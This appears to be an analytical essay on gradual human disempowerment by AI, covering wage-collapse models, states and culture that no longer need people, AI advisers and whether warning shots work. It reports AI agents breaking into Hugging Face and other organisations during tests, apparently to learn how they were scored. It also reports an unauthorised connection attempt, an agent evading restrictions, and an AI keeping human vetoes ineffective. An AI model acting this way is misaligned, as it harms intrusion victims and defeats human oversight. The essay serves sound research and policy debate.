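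A country can also keep the power to hold its government to account while losing the skill to make decisions without automation. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, automated monitoring of welfare benefits in the Netherlands led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and helped to bring about the government's resignation in 2021. Dutch institutions could still hold ministers to account, but a resignation doesn't supply officials who can judge thousands of cases by hand. A country without such officials could vote out one government after another and still be unable to take decisions back from the automated system.

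### Low influence and permanent loss

Having little influence now is different from having lost it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of restoring it. The paper describes a sequence in which people hand over important decisions, their influence erodes, and they lose the means of restoring it, and it argues that each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone doesn't show that people have lost those means, since they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

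By this standard, neither the count of coalitions nor the fall in doctors' detection rates is evidence of permanent loss, though both could be early steps towards it. The standard is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "realistic". A country that could restore human judgement to its courts and ministries only by accepting ten years of worse services has not strictly lost the ability to do so. But Boudreaux's argument about cost applies here, because voters might reject that trade every time someone offered it. Whether this is permanent disempowerment or a free choice is partly a question of values. I would count it as permanent if the disruption needed to reverse course keeps growing while people put it off, since each generation then has less of a choice than the one before.

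People can delegate most of a task and still be able to take it back. An airline pilot may let the autopilot fly nearly the whole route, but she can switch it off and must keep proving that she can fly without it. A town council that votes on every planning decision has far more formal control than the pilot, but if an AI system drafts all its options and its last planner retired five years ago, the council is far less able to do the work itself.

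## How people can lose influence while their lives improve

The people of that town may be happy with their council. The AI system's plans are better than the old planner's, applications take days instead of months, and hardly anyone attends meetings because there is little to complain about. Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies could end up like this, and they have a theory of how.

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also steer institutions without trying, because institutions depend on them, and even an idea needs people to repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence gives people more influence than their deliberate choices do, since an institution that treats people badly enough loses the people it needs.

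If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, institutions could neglect people and still function. People would also have less power to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike has little effect on a company that doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. Companies and countries that keep people in their old roles out of loyalty would then lose ground to competitors. Institutions as a whole can drift away from what people want even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

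The first people to hand over control don't feel any loss. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a possible sequence of events. A financial firm makes money because its AI trades better than people do, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Signs that AI systems are pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people appear only after that. A director could follow all of these events closely and still vote to do what the AI recommends every time.

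### Wages that rise before they collapse

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has been about 60% of GDP for over a century. To earn money, companies therefore mostly have to make things that working people want. If AI systems did most of the work, a smaller share of income would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to care what workers wanted.

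Besides competition, Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of running it, while a person takes years to train. Employing a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, so companies run short of staff and have another reason to automate. This last pressure counts somewhat against the claim that people lose influence partly because the change feels gradual, since here they speed up the loss by expecting it.

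One graph of this change shows wages growing for a while and then collapsing before machines can do everything. It draws on simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do.

Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, making a slide and noticing that a student looks confused. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, and walking over rough ground ranks much higher. In their model, at any moment machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises exponentially. Producing anything takes all kinds of tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

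Automation therefore pushes wages in both directions. Output grows, and the tasks that only people can do become more valuable because everything else waits for them. But the same number of workers must crowd into fewer kinds of task. Early on the growth in output matters more, and later the crowding does. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, people stay scarce as long as

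Φ < *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

Beyond that point there are too many workers for the tasks that machines can't do. Some have to do the same tasks as machines, and everybody's wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). If output and wages both start at 1, their equations become

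output = [Φ⁵ ÷ 10,000 + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4)

wage = [output × (1 − Φ)]⁵

until Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. The table works these out.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
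| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, peaking when machines can do 82% of tasks, then fall by 85% while machines take on only another 9% of tasks. Output never falls. When machines can do 80% of tasks, workers earn more than ever and still receive nearly everything the economy produces, so anyone judging the transition by their pay would think it was going very well.

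Korinek and Suh also simulate how long this might take, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of output. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. A rough calculation for the five-year case gives a similar date. The simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so without new investment, labour stops being scarce when 82% of tasks (4.6 ÷ 5.6) are automated. The automated share rises by almost 8 percentage points a year, so it reaches 82% after 2.7 years. New investment delays that point a little.

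Once wages have collapsed, the economy in these scenarios settles into growth of 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. Growth would be the highest in history while wages were a little over a third of their starting level.

The wage collapse depends on assuming a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there are always enough tasks that AI can't do, wages rise forever. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. In the model, a single household owns all the capital and gets richer throughout. The model measures pay, so any conclusions about influence are inferences.

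Even so, the model suggests that life would feel normal until wages collapsed, when few people could miss the size of the pay cut. By then, people would have much less power to respond, because a threat to stop working has little force when machines can do the job. Korinek and Suh find that a society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them. Voters would have to choose this while wages were still rising, and give up a growing share of the output that full automation would bring.

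### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. They follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on citizens for work, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has to offer them something in return. Dictators also need police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence limits how badly governments can behave before they collapse, though many have still treated people they needed terribly.

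The oil states that Kulveit mentions are the closest thing to a test of this. Their rulers can use oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, but they still need soldiers. Automated police could reduce that need, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it began. If oil money does weaken democracy, AI could weaken it more.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing ones. The surveillance that reduced crime would also make protest hopeless.

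Pensioners are a counterexample. Rich democracies no longer need most of them as workers or soldiers, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among millions of people the state does need, who are their children or expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if the state needed none of the voters.

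Military decisions may be the hardest to watch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in small ways that nobody detects until people have already given up their authority, and notes that research still lacks a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for armed forces. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that managing attention better would not solve the problem, even though governments tend to focus on conspicuous minor issues and neglect less visible major ones. It holds that institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and so have a reason to remove it. People would then lose power even though they could still vote, whether or not the change felt gradual. The paper asserts this more than it demonstrates it, but it shows how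 a pessimist can accept the weak claim about felt continuity without needing the strong one.

### Culture that people enjoy but don't steer

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture a little like a population of organisms. Recipes, songs, religions and political ideas spread from person to person, and some help people more than others do. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it has usually died out with them or their community. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, and increasingly talk to one another, so an idea could spread without benefiting people.

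A small example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts went into the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now fall into similar behaviour. This did little harm, but Sydney has spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

For most people, the change could again feel like an improvement. An AI companion has unlimited patience and affection, and AI systems can make music and stories to suit one person's taste. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish while having little influence, but it is a poor guide to how people could lose influence through changes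 that feel like improvements, because Indigenous peoples lost theirs through conquest and dispossession.

Culture seems the weakest of the three cases. Harmful ideologies have lasted for centuries with only human hosts, so the need for human hosts, which AI would remove, was never a very strict limit. It is also hard to say what a culture that people steer would look like, since culture shapes what people want. The case matters mainly because people who get their news and arguments from AI systems will also use those systems to judge whether they are losing influence over the economy and the state.

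### Why a repair in one place can do damage in another

These systems can correct each other, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm from one to another. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people has a similar reason to lobby against rules that protect those people.

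They also argue that fixing a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 70 comes from taxes on workers. After automation it raises 90 from AI companies and 10 from workers, and it pays citizens an income worth 60. The payments are humane, and they may be the only way to keep people out of poverty. But citizens, who used to supply most of the government's money, now get most of their own income from it. The economic problem has become a political one, because citizens depend on a state that needs them less than before.

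If the payments arrived in time, they would also hide the wage collapse, the one event in Korinek and Suh's model that people could hardly miss. Life would go on feeling normal after wages fell.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they can read and say, which makes it harder for them to hold it to account. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes the state more vulnerable if AI systems are shaping what voters believe. Laws that limit AI directly are expensive, and the more expensive they are, the more reason companies have to get round them. A country that keeps such laws may also fall behind others that don't, and the most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. They recommend measuring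 human influence, improving democratic processes and doing more research, but they say no one has a concrete plan that would plausibly work.

### Small harms that end in a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could go on indefinitely without a crisis. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead describes how many smaller harms could weaken society over time until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis, likens it to a boiling frog, and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, the usual picture of abrupt takeover.

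Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Hackers break in through household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Governments can't restore order, partly because years of disinformation have left people unable to trust each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

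The attack does so much damage because the earlier harms have weakened society's ability to absorb a shock. Suppose that a society can survive any shock up to size 10, and that AI-related harms lower this limit by 1 a year. The society would survive a shock of size 4 after five years, but the same shock would destroy it after seven. Until a shock arrives, daily life may look the same whether the limit is 10 or 3. Kasirzadeh's path can therefore feel gradual only until a shock ends it, whereas relative disempowerment could feel gradual indefinitely.

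Lives also don't improve in her scenario. With four jobs in ten gone, many people would know that something was badly wrong. But they might still treat unemployment, hacking and propaganda as separate, survivable problems and never consider their combined effect.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since supply chains and most economies recovered.

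Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already combined a slow decline with a sudden end in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he predicts that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. For example, a city might use AI to reduce recorded crime, and the figures might fall every year mainly because people stop reporting crimes. Christiano also expects training to produce influence-seeking behaviour, which could eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Unlike his account, the one by Kulveit and colleagues works even if no AI system seeks influence.

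All of these accounts assume that societies let the process continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this, pointing out that societies push back.

### Could AI advisers speak for people?

People could use capable AI systems to protect their influence. An aligned adviser, one that reliably pursues what its user wants, could read every law and argue for its user as fast as any company's AI. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals, and 80,000 Hours lists the hope that advanced AI will help people through these problems as one reason to worry less about them.

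Even a perfectly loyal adviser may not help with competition. The hammer manufacturer's adviser would still tell him to buy the robots. Advisers would help more if they could negotiate an agreement among all the manufacturers to keep some staff, and if the manufacturers could trust each other to honor it. Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs would need an agreement of this kind. Probably the most important open question about this proposal is whether advisers would make such agreements easier to enforce.

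Relying on an adviser could also cost people influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who repeatedly takes advice from an AI system, whose influence over them can grow as they go on. It measures disempowerment roughly as

what the person could have achieved without an adviser − what they can now expect to achieve

with both judged by the goals they had at the start. The measure adds up the losses that come with the relationship and subtracts a credit if the adviser is benevolent. If the losses came to 25 and the credit to 30, the person would be 5 better off, yet could achieve much less without the adviser than before. Their goals haven't changed, but they depend on the adviser staying benevolent.

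*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming competition. It considers a single AI agent that has to protect people's welfare and also has a goal of its own. Whatever that goal is, people's power to overrule the agent is a disadvantage to it. Its best strategy can therefore be to look after people and manage them so that they keep a veto that no longer has any effect. The result applies to an idealised agent, and a real adviser might value its user's independence for its own sake, but an adviser whose only duty is to keep people well off has no reason to keep them in charge.

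People may also misjudge how much an adviser has influenced them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where relying on AI distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs. By this definition, deferring to an AI isn't necessarily disempowering. A patient who follows good medical advice, for example, isn't disempowered. The danger for society is that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work no longer reflects human values and a person only appears to be in charge.

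### Could people keep control by owning the machines?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital. If everyone owned a share of the machines, or if governments taxed the profits and distributed the revenue, people would stay rich and could presumably keep deciding what the economy produces. This is a serious objection to the idea that people could lose influence while their lives improve, because ownership gives them a formal right to decide.

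*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a version of this in which AI agents operate through companies with human owners. In response to the worry that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment, it argues that owners would be unlikely to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals, that governments could redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs, and that other kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies. The last two answers rely on governments, which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, AI would make less dependent on voters.

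Ownership may not preserve influence even where the law protects it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This can happen even to people who are getting richer. Suppose that total wealth grows by 18% a year, the growth rate from Korinek and Suh's simulations, but one family's wealth grows by 10% because it spends part of its returns. After ten years the family is 2.6 times richer, but its share of the total, which is what counts in a shareholder vote, has halved.

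The aristocrats lost out to other people, so their history doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose out in the same way. For that to happen, the growing share would have to go to companies in which AI systems make the decisions and human owners only approve them. An owner who overrules the AI systems may lose money, like the board in the 80,000 Hours example, and can usually avoid the loss by approving their decisions.

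### If everyone is well off, what has gone wrong?

Some people would be content with this outcome. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions could look like a utopia in which people flourish under benevolent AI systems, and that humanity might one day willingly hand over control to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. It worries mainly about people handing over control by accident, in a way few of them would endorse. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable version an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals they had chosen.

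Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also rejects a future in which people live comfortably but have little influence. In an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, adapted from a Harvard lecture and giving his own views, he imagines companies that do almost everything without people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks people could lose their authority through many sensible decisions to delegate, even if AI systems are safe and kind. People would become passengers in a very nice car. He thinks many in the field privately regard this outcome as inevitable, and he calls their attitude the "silent consensus".

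Ball wants people to stay in charge even if machines are cleverer. A citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. He also thinks civilisation belongs to people because they built it. Someone who cares only about how well lives go will not find this convincing, and Ball admits to being a human chauvinist. He has a better answer to the objection that people don't control the world even now. He agrees that no collective "we" is in control, but says that no other species seriously competes with people for control over resources, and AI systems might.

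Even people who value only welfare have a practical reason to care about influence. Without it, their lives will go well only as long as society develops in ways that suit them. If it stops doing so, they will need some way to change its direction, and years of improvement will have given them no reason to check whether they still have one.

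## Why warning signs may be missing or ignored

People whose lives keep improving may need some event to make them check how much influence they still have. Many people who work on AI policy expect that event to be a warning shot. But a warning may never come, in which case somebody has to create a signal. People may also explain warnings away, and then a louder signal may not help much.

### What a useful warning needs

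A useful warning shot is visible, traceable to the danger in question, serious enough to prompt a response, and early enough to leave time to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, adds further conditions. The event should be sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly, and it should surprise them, or they will treat it as more of what they expected. It should also turn them against further AI development rather than towards it, and somebody should have a policy ready to propose. The post calls for an immediate halt to work on the most advanced AI, so its standard for a successful warning shot is high.

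Serious events don't always alarm people. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The attack did no physical damage, but the operator shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated and destructive, but the pipeline attack made a bigger impression because it disrupted more people's daily lives.

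A slow loss of influence does badly on all four conditions.

| Condition | An AI agent breaks into a company | A ministry hands its decisions to AI over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The company can report a crime | Outsiders can't see how many cases a person still reads |
| Traceable | Investigators can follow the agent's actions | Each step has an ordinary reason, such as a tight budget |
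| Serious | Anyone can see that something went wrong | Service may improve |
| Early | It can happen while people can still switch the agent off | The early signs are trivial |

Even sudden events can be hard to trace to a cause. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), technical failures in November 2026 temporarily stopped US air travel and disrupted some banking services. The failures followed months of news about AI hackers and might have looked like a warning, but the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems. If people can't readily tell whether AI caused an outage, they will find it much harder to tell whether it caused a gradual decline in voters' influence.

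The conditions also work against each other, because a slow loss tends to become serious only after it has become hard to reverse. Suppose the benefits office has 100 experienced caseworkers and needs 40 of them to take its decisions back from the AI system. Each year a tenth of those who remain leave, and the office doesn't replace them. After five years it has 59. It drops below 40 during the ninth year, without any event to mark the change, and after twelve years it has 28. If a newspaper exposes hundreds of wrongful refusals in the fifth year, the office can respond by taking its decisions back, but if the same story appears in the twelfth year, the public will be just as angry and the office will first have to spend years training new caseworkers. The scandal is also more likely to come late, since missed errors pile up as the number of letters grows.

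Armed forces may already be some way along this path. In 2017, the US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to process surveillance data and help choose targets. According to the LessWrong post, an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it, image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it five times faster again. This fiftyfold speedup came in stages over years, mostly in secret. Operators who distrust the system reportedly lose their doubts as they use it. Its successes help its own side, so commanders want more of it.

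Armed robots have followed a similar course. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and again in 2024, causing regional outrage that soon faded. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the press covers such assaults mostly as defence-industry news. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which gives any country a good reason to want them.

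### Smoke under the door

The best-known argument that no clear warning will come is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far off to prepare for and who expected to know when the time came.

In an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

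If three people each had a 75% chance of responding, independently of one another, then at least one of them would respond in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of groups. In fact only three groups in eight did, or 38%, which is what one would expect if each person had about a 15% chance. Eight groups is a small number, but the gap is very large. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm, and each person takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well.

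Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. If leading researchers can't tell how close their field is to a breakthrough, outsiders are unlikely to know either.

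He also describes how people explain away each advance. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a computer could play chess well without much general intelligence. That conclusion was reasonable, but people can draw a similar one after every advance and stay nearly as relaxed as before.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but people sitting with calm actors stayed put. She suspects that alarms mostly work by waking people up, or because an authority such as a university insists that everyone leave.

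According to Grace, people more often respond to unclear danger by becoming concerned step by step. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She thinks the world came to worry about the ozone layer this way. A few scientists raised the problem, others investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence was strong. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, also started with a few worried people and grew despite opposition from other scientists. On this view, embarrassment slows people down but doesn't stop them, and concern can grow without a single decisive event.

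A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, argued that the rarity of alarms for most risks isn't necessarily good news. It takes resources to set up a way of alerting everyone to a danger at once, so most dangers don't have one. Grace partly agrees, since she points out that people built fire alarms. She suggests writing cautious rules well before an emergency, when nobody can mistake them for panic.

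Grace's account is the more hopeful one for a slow loss of influence, because a process that takes decades leaves plenty of time for concern to grow. But someone still has to investigate the danger and produce findings that others accept. Scientists could do this for ozone because they could measure it, but there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their government. The students in the experiment were at least coughing, whereas people who are losing control of a comfortable society may feel no discomfort that needs explaining.

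### Whether a warning would change anything

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments would probably waste even a clear warning about AI. He treats Covid as a practice run. Some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and many people suspect, without proof, that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Soares thinks a ban on such research should have been easy because few people benefit from it, governments often fund it, and the pandemic had just killed millions. Yet there was no global ban. He expects governments to do worse on AI, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

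In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noted that Covid is only one case and that governments are sometimes good at hard things and bad at easier ones. He suggested about a 10% chance that they would act sensibly on AI. Others mentioned that nuclear weapons have spread slowly, although many states had strong reasons to want them. Someone replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread and could put pressure on smaller countries.

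Fabian Schimpf raised a more basic objection, that most governments officially believed the virus came from animals and so did not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered that governments had neglected vaccine technology too, which protects against viruses from any source. That seems a good answer, though it makes Soares's case more about general incompetence than about laboratories.

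In a comment, Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody wants them much. Armies didn't find chemical weapons very effective, and manufacturers could fairly easily replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. By that standard, delegating people's work to AI systems that do it well would be among the hardest things to restrict. A warning can also make people want a technology more, as when physicists warned the US government that an atomic bomb was possible and the government built one.

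AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought Soares was focusing on the wrong thing. They mainly hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behave. Two other commenters tried to quantify the whole chain of events.

| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond | 80% shift effort towards safety | 50% have a good plan, and 35% can get it carried out |
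| The response averts catastrophe | 70% | 5% |
| Overall | under 6% | about 0.7% |

Larsen thought a warning was unlikely but would work if it came, while Lifland thought one was likely but would achieve very little. Both called these rough guesses.

Lifland's view depends on people failing to use warnings, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described how that might happen. He expected people to say that the company's chief executive was evil and that the event showed nothing about AI in general. A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that AI agents in general are hard to control, and that a break-in by an AI agent is twice as likely if they are. After *n* independent break-ins, the odds that agents are hard to control are

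(1 ÷ 4) × 2^*n*

| Break-ins | Someone who adds them up | Someone who blames each company separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |

The person in the right-hand column reacts sensibly to each break-in, but goes back to 20% after blaming the company, so the fourth break-in affects them no more than the first. They are like the managers at the benefits office, who judged each cut on its own. But if one badly designed test caused all four break-ins, the person would be right to blame the company, and the four would amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

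What people make of a warning depends on what they already believed. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes how its author took first seeing a computer talk as a warning shot, because they had spent years working out what that would mean. It also argues that several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Decades of films and books have prepared people for a machine that escapes, but hardly anyone has thought about what to conclude when a ministry's last experienced caseworker retires.

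### The summer and autumn of 2026

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that things would go from seeming fine to being lost with no useful warning. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that this now looks less likely, and events in 2026 support that view. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

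According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Toronto company Cohere later reported that Qwen, a Chinese-developed model, had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation during testing.

These were good warnings by the four conditions. They were visible, the companies themselves traced them to AI, and they came while people could still stop the agents. They were less serious than they might have been, since the public lost no service it relied on. If Habryka's prediction had been entirely right, people would have blamed only OpenAI, but disclosures by other companies made that harder.

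The responses began within days. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky AI models. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Altman declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley. The day before, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Yuqing Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case meritless but accepts that the break-in was serious.

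Whether a response is binding depends on who can enforce it.

| Response | When | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | August and September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October | Late September | OpenAI |
| Heads of six technology companies sign a White House accord on safety checks | 29 September | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
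| Bills on shutdown powers and pre-release reviews | July and November | Nobody unless Congress passes them |
| Lawsuit over the break-in | 29 September | A court, if the campaign group wins |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates AI companies | Confirmed on 30 September | The FTC |
| New York's law on advanced AI | In force from January 2027 | The state |

So far, only the responses in the last two rows are backed by law, and neither clearly resulted from the July attack. Axios reported that the FTC had started its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and New York settled its law in the spring. The binding responses therefore came mostly from earlier concern, and those that followed the attack were voluntary or unfinished.

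OpenAI responded quickly, as Hubinger and Shah would have hoped, but its August pause in some of its training lasted only two weeks. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and by 3 September it was releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Larsen had expected a warning shot to make OpenAI move most of its resources into safety research. Habryka had offered to bet against him, and looks closer to the truth. OpenAI went further after another agent got round its restrictions on 20 September. It paused more of its work, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI still decides for itself when such a pause ends.

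The federal government's approach remained voluntary after the attack. A presidential order of 2 June, six weeks before the attack, had asked for a voluntary scheme under which developers could let officials examine new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly ruled out using that scheme for compulsory licensing. The September accord, also voluntary, relies on internal and external auditors, and according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves.

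By early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on what a safety law should contain or whether it should override state laws, but the attention had lasted. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the poll asked about the two together, some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue agents. Members of both parties also set up a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

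The government responded faster to another scandal that autumn. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a company already facing allegations that it helped to get restricted AI chips to China. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Officials may already have been preparing both steps, which would partly explain the speed. The government also had legal powers it could use at once, and Congress had several bills on chip exports waiting. After the July attack, the government had a stronger reason to act on AI safety but fewer tools ready.

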